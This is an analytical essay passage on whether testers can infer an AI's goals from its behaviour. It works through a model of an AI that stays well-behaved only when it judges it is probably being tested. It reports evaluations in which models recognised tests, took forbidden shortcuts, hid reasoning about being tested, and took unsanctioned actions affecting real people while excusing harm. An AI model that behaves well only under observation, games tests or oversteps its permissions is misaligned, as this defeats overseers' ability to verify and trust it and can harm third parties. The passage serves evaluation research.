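Real testers see only what the AI does in tests, so they need assumptions about its planning to predict what it will do in deployment. If any planner is possible, so is any behavior in deployment. For example, one planner picks the good option in every test and the harmful one afterwards, whatever the goal. *Value Alignment Verification* avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is rational, but testers can't confirm that assumption from the test results.

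### An AI that may be in a test

Even a perfectly rational AI can pass tests without having an acceptable goal. Suppose that entering the building site is worth b to the AI in deployment. In a test, entering gains it nothing and costs it L, perhaps because its developer would retrain it. If the AI thinks it is in a test with probability q, it stays out when

(1 − q) × b ≤ q × L

| AI's probability that this is a test | It stays out if b is at most |
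|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 × L |
| 0.5 | L |
| 0.1 | L / 9 |

If an AI is 90% sure during tests that it is being tested, but thinks there is only a 10% chance of this once deployed, it will pass every test and then enter the site if b is between L/9 and 9L. Passing another 10,000 tests of the same kind would show only that b is below 9L, which the first test already showed. If the AI is always certain when it is being tested, passing sets no upper limit on b, and the site in deployment is in effect a state that no test can reach.

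Any goal that the AI can pursue better after passing its tests gives it a reason to behave well until then, even if it doesn't value passing for its own sake. To narrow the set of goals consistent with the AI's behavior, the tester needs tests that the AI finds harder to tell from deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, places models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and checks whether they sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also tests whether the models can distinguish the simulation from real use. In tests of two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when prompted to, so it couldn't rule out that they behave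 differently outside the tests.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch bad behavior are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". These trends make bad actions harder for people to notice, but they don't show that models' goals have become worse.

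Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 before releasing it in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

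cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't reveal how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. The objection matters for inferring goals. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests make its goals look too good, and if it behaves worse, they make them look too bad.

There is some evidence of each. For a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

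This was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The two percentages also fit both a harmless explanation for the drop and a worrying one. The model may have taken the extra line as a hint that people would object to shortcuts, or it may have wanted the shortcut and avoided it only because someone was measuring.

An AI can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

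In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. That would fit a harmless goal combined with a false belief. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This fits better with a goal that gives little weight to such harm, combined with reasoning that finds excuses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may not act on the belief it reports when asked.

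Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of the test. Improved training could have removed harmful goals, but models that behaved better because they recognized the test could still have them.

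### Inferring reward functions from language models

Researchers have started trying to infer language models' reward functions directly. Bou and colleagues mention work by Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), who used IRL to reconstruct training goals and found inconsistent preferences. Bou and colleagues object that such methods usually return a single, possibly overconfident reward, so their own audit computes a posterior distribution over rewards.

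That audit compares a model trained to be less toxic with the original. Each pair of texts, one from each model, continues the same prompt for about 20 tokens. Bou and colleagues assume that the trained model's text usually has the higher reward, with noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model. They start with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero for each feature weight.

This setup leaves out several possible goals before any data arrive. The reward depends on the continuation and not on the prompt, so no choice of weights can represent "write politely in tests and rudely elsewhere". The setup also treats each continuation as a complete task, which excludes plans that extend over many steps. And since the data only compare the trained model with the original, a preference that both models share equally would barely show up in the data.

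The posterior is also less narrow than it may seem. Bou and colleagues measure its spread by adding up the log variances of all the weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this total was −196 after single-round inference and −897 when they updated the posterior over five rounds. That is a huge reduction in volume, but it is spread over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers this model uses to represent a piece of text, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. Accuracy was similar in both cases, so the narrower posterior wasn't clearly closer to the truth.

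Bou and colleagues repeated the audit with helpfulness as the training goal. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 72.5% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for a model eight times as large, so it ranked more than a quarter of pairs incorrectly. Such an audit can help show what training changed, but it can't support a claim about every goal the model might have.

### Evidence from inside the model

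Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to behavior alone, and they give an example of how looking inside an agent could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call.

The calculations behind the call differ, however. In one version, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the calculation would know which goal she has, provided that the quantity labeled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. In a trained network, the quantities are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

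When Claude Mythos 5 takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, Anthropic's analysis of its internal states indicates that it is aware of crossing a line. This is evidence against the explanation that the model doesn't recognize such actions as wrong, but it doesn't show why the model takes them anyway.

Researchers can also change a model's internal states. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov summarizes one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of test sessions, the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed these representations, the model cooperated slightly more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive.

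In the building-site example, suppression would lower q during the test. If it lowered q from 0.9 to 0.1 and the AI still stayed out, the limit on b would fall from 9L to L/9, and the AI would also stay out in deployment. For this to support a certificate, the tester would have to show that suppression makes the AI as unsuspecting as it is in deployment and doesn't otherwise change its behavior. A certificate based on reading goals directly would also need evidence that no other goal, perhaps one that is inactive during the tests, can influence the AI's choices.

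### Evidence from training

Researchers could also use a model's training history to judge some goals implausible. They would need a reliable rule for predicting goals from training, and would have to test it on models whose goals they know. Brown and Young's work on maze agents is a small start, since the agents' training histories helped to predict their preferences.

Even a known fault in a large model is hard to explain. After the July incident, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning but couldn't find a single root cause. Such reasoning has become less common across the company's released models, which Anthropic suspects is due to newer training environments. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

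### Claims that need no goal

Instead of certifying a model's goals, a tester can make a weaker claim about its behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behavior. It argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment, and neither argument requires knowing which goal a model has.

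Such an argument has to show that its parts wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If both fail whenever the model recognizes a test, both could miss it up to 10% of the time. The *Risk Report* lists undetected test awareness among its limitations. Anthropic has since described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

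A tester could also put an upper bound on how often an AI misbehaves. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs contain no serious violation, the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the AI's goals are. The runs must be typical of deployment, and the AI must behave the same way in both. Sampling runs from deployment meets both conditions as long as the AI and its uses stay the same. But any harm in those runs is real, and the count includes only the violations that monitors catch. The bound may also be too loose to be of much use, since an AI that completes a million runs a day could commit almost 1,000 serious violations daily and stay within the bound.
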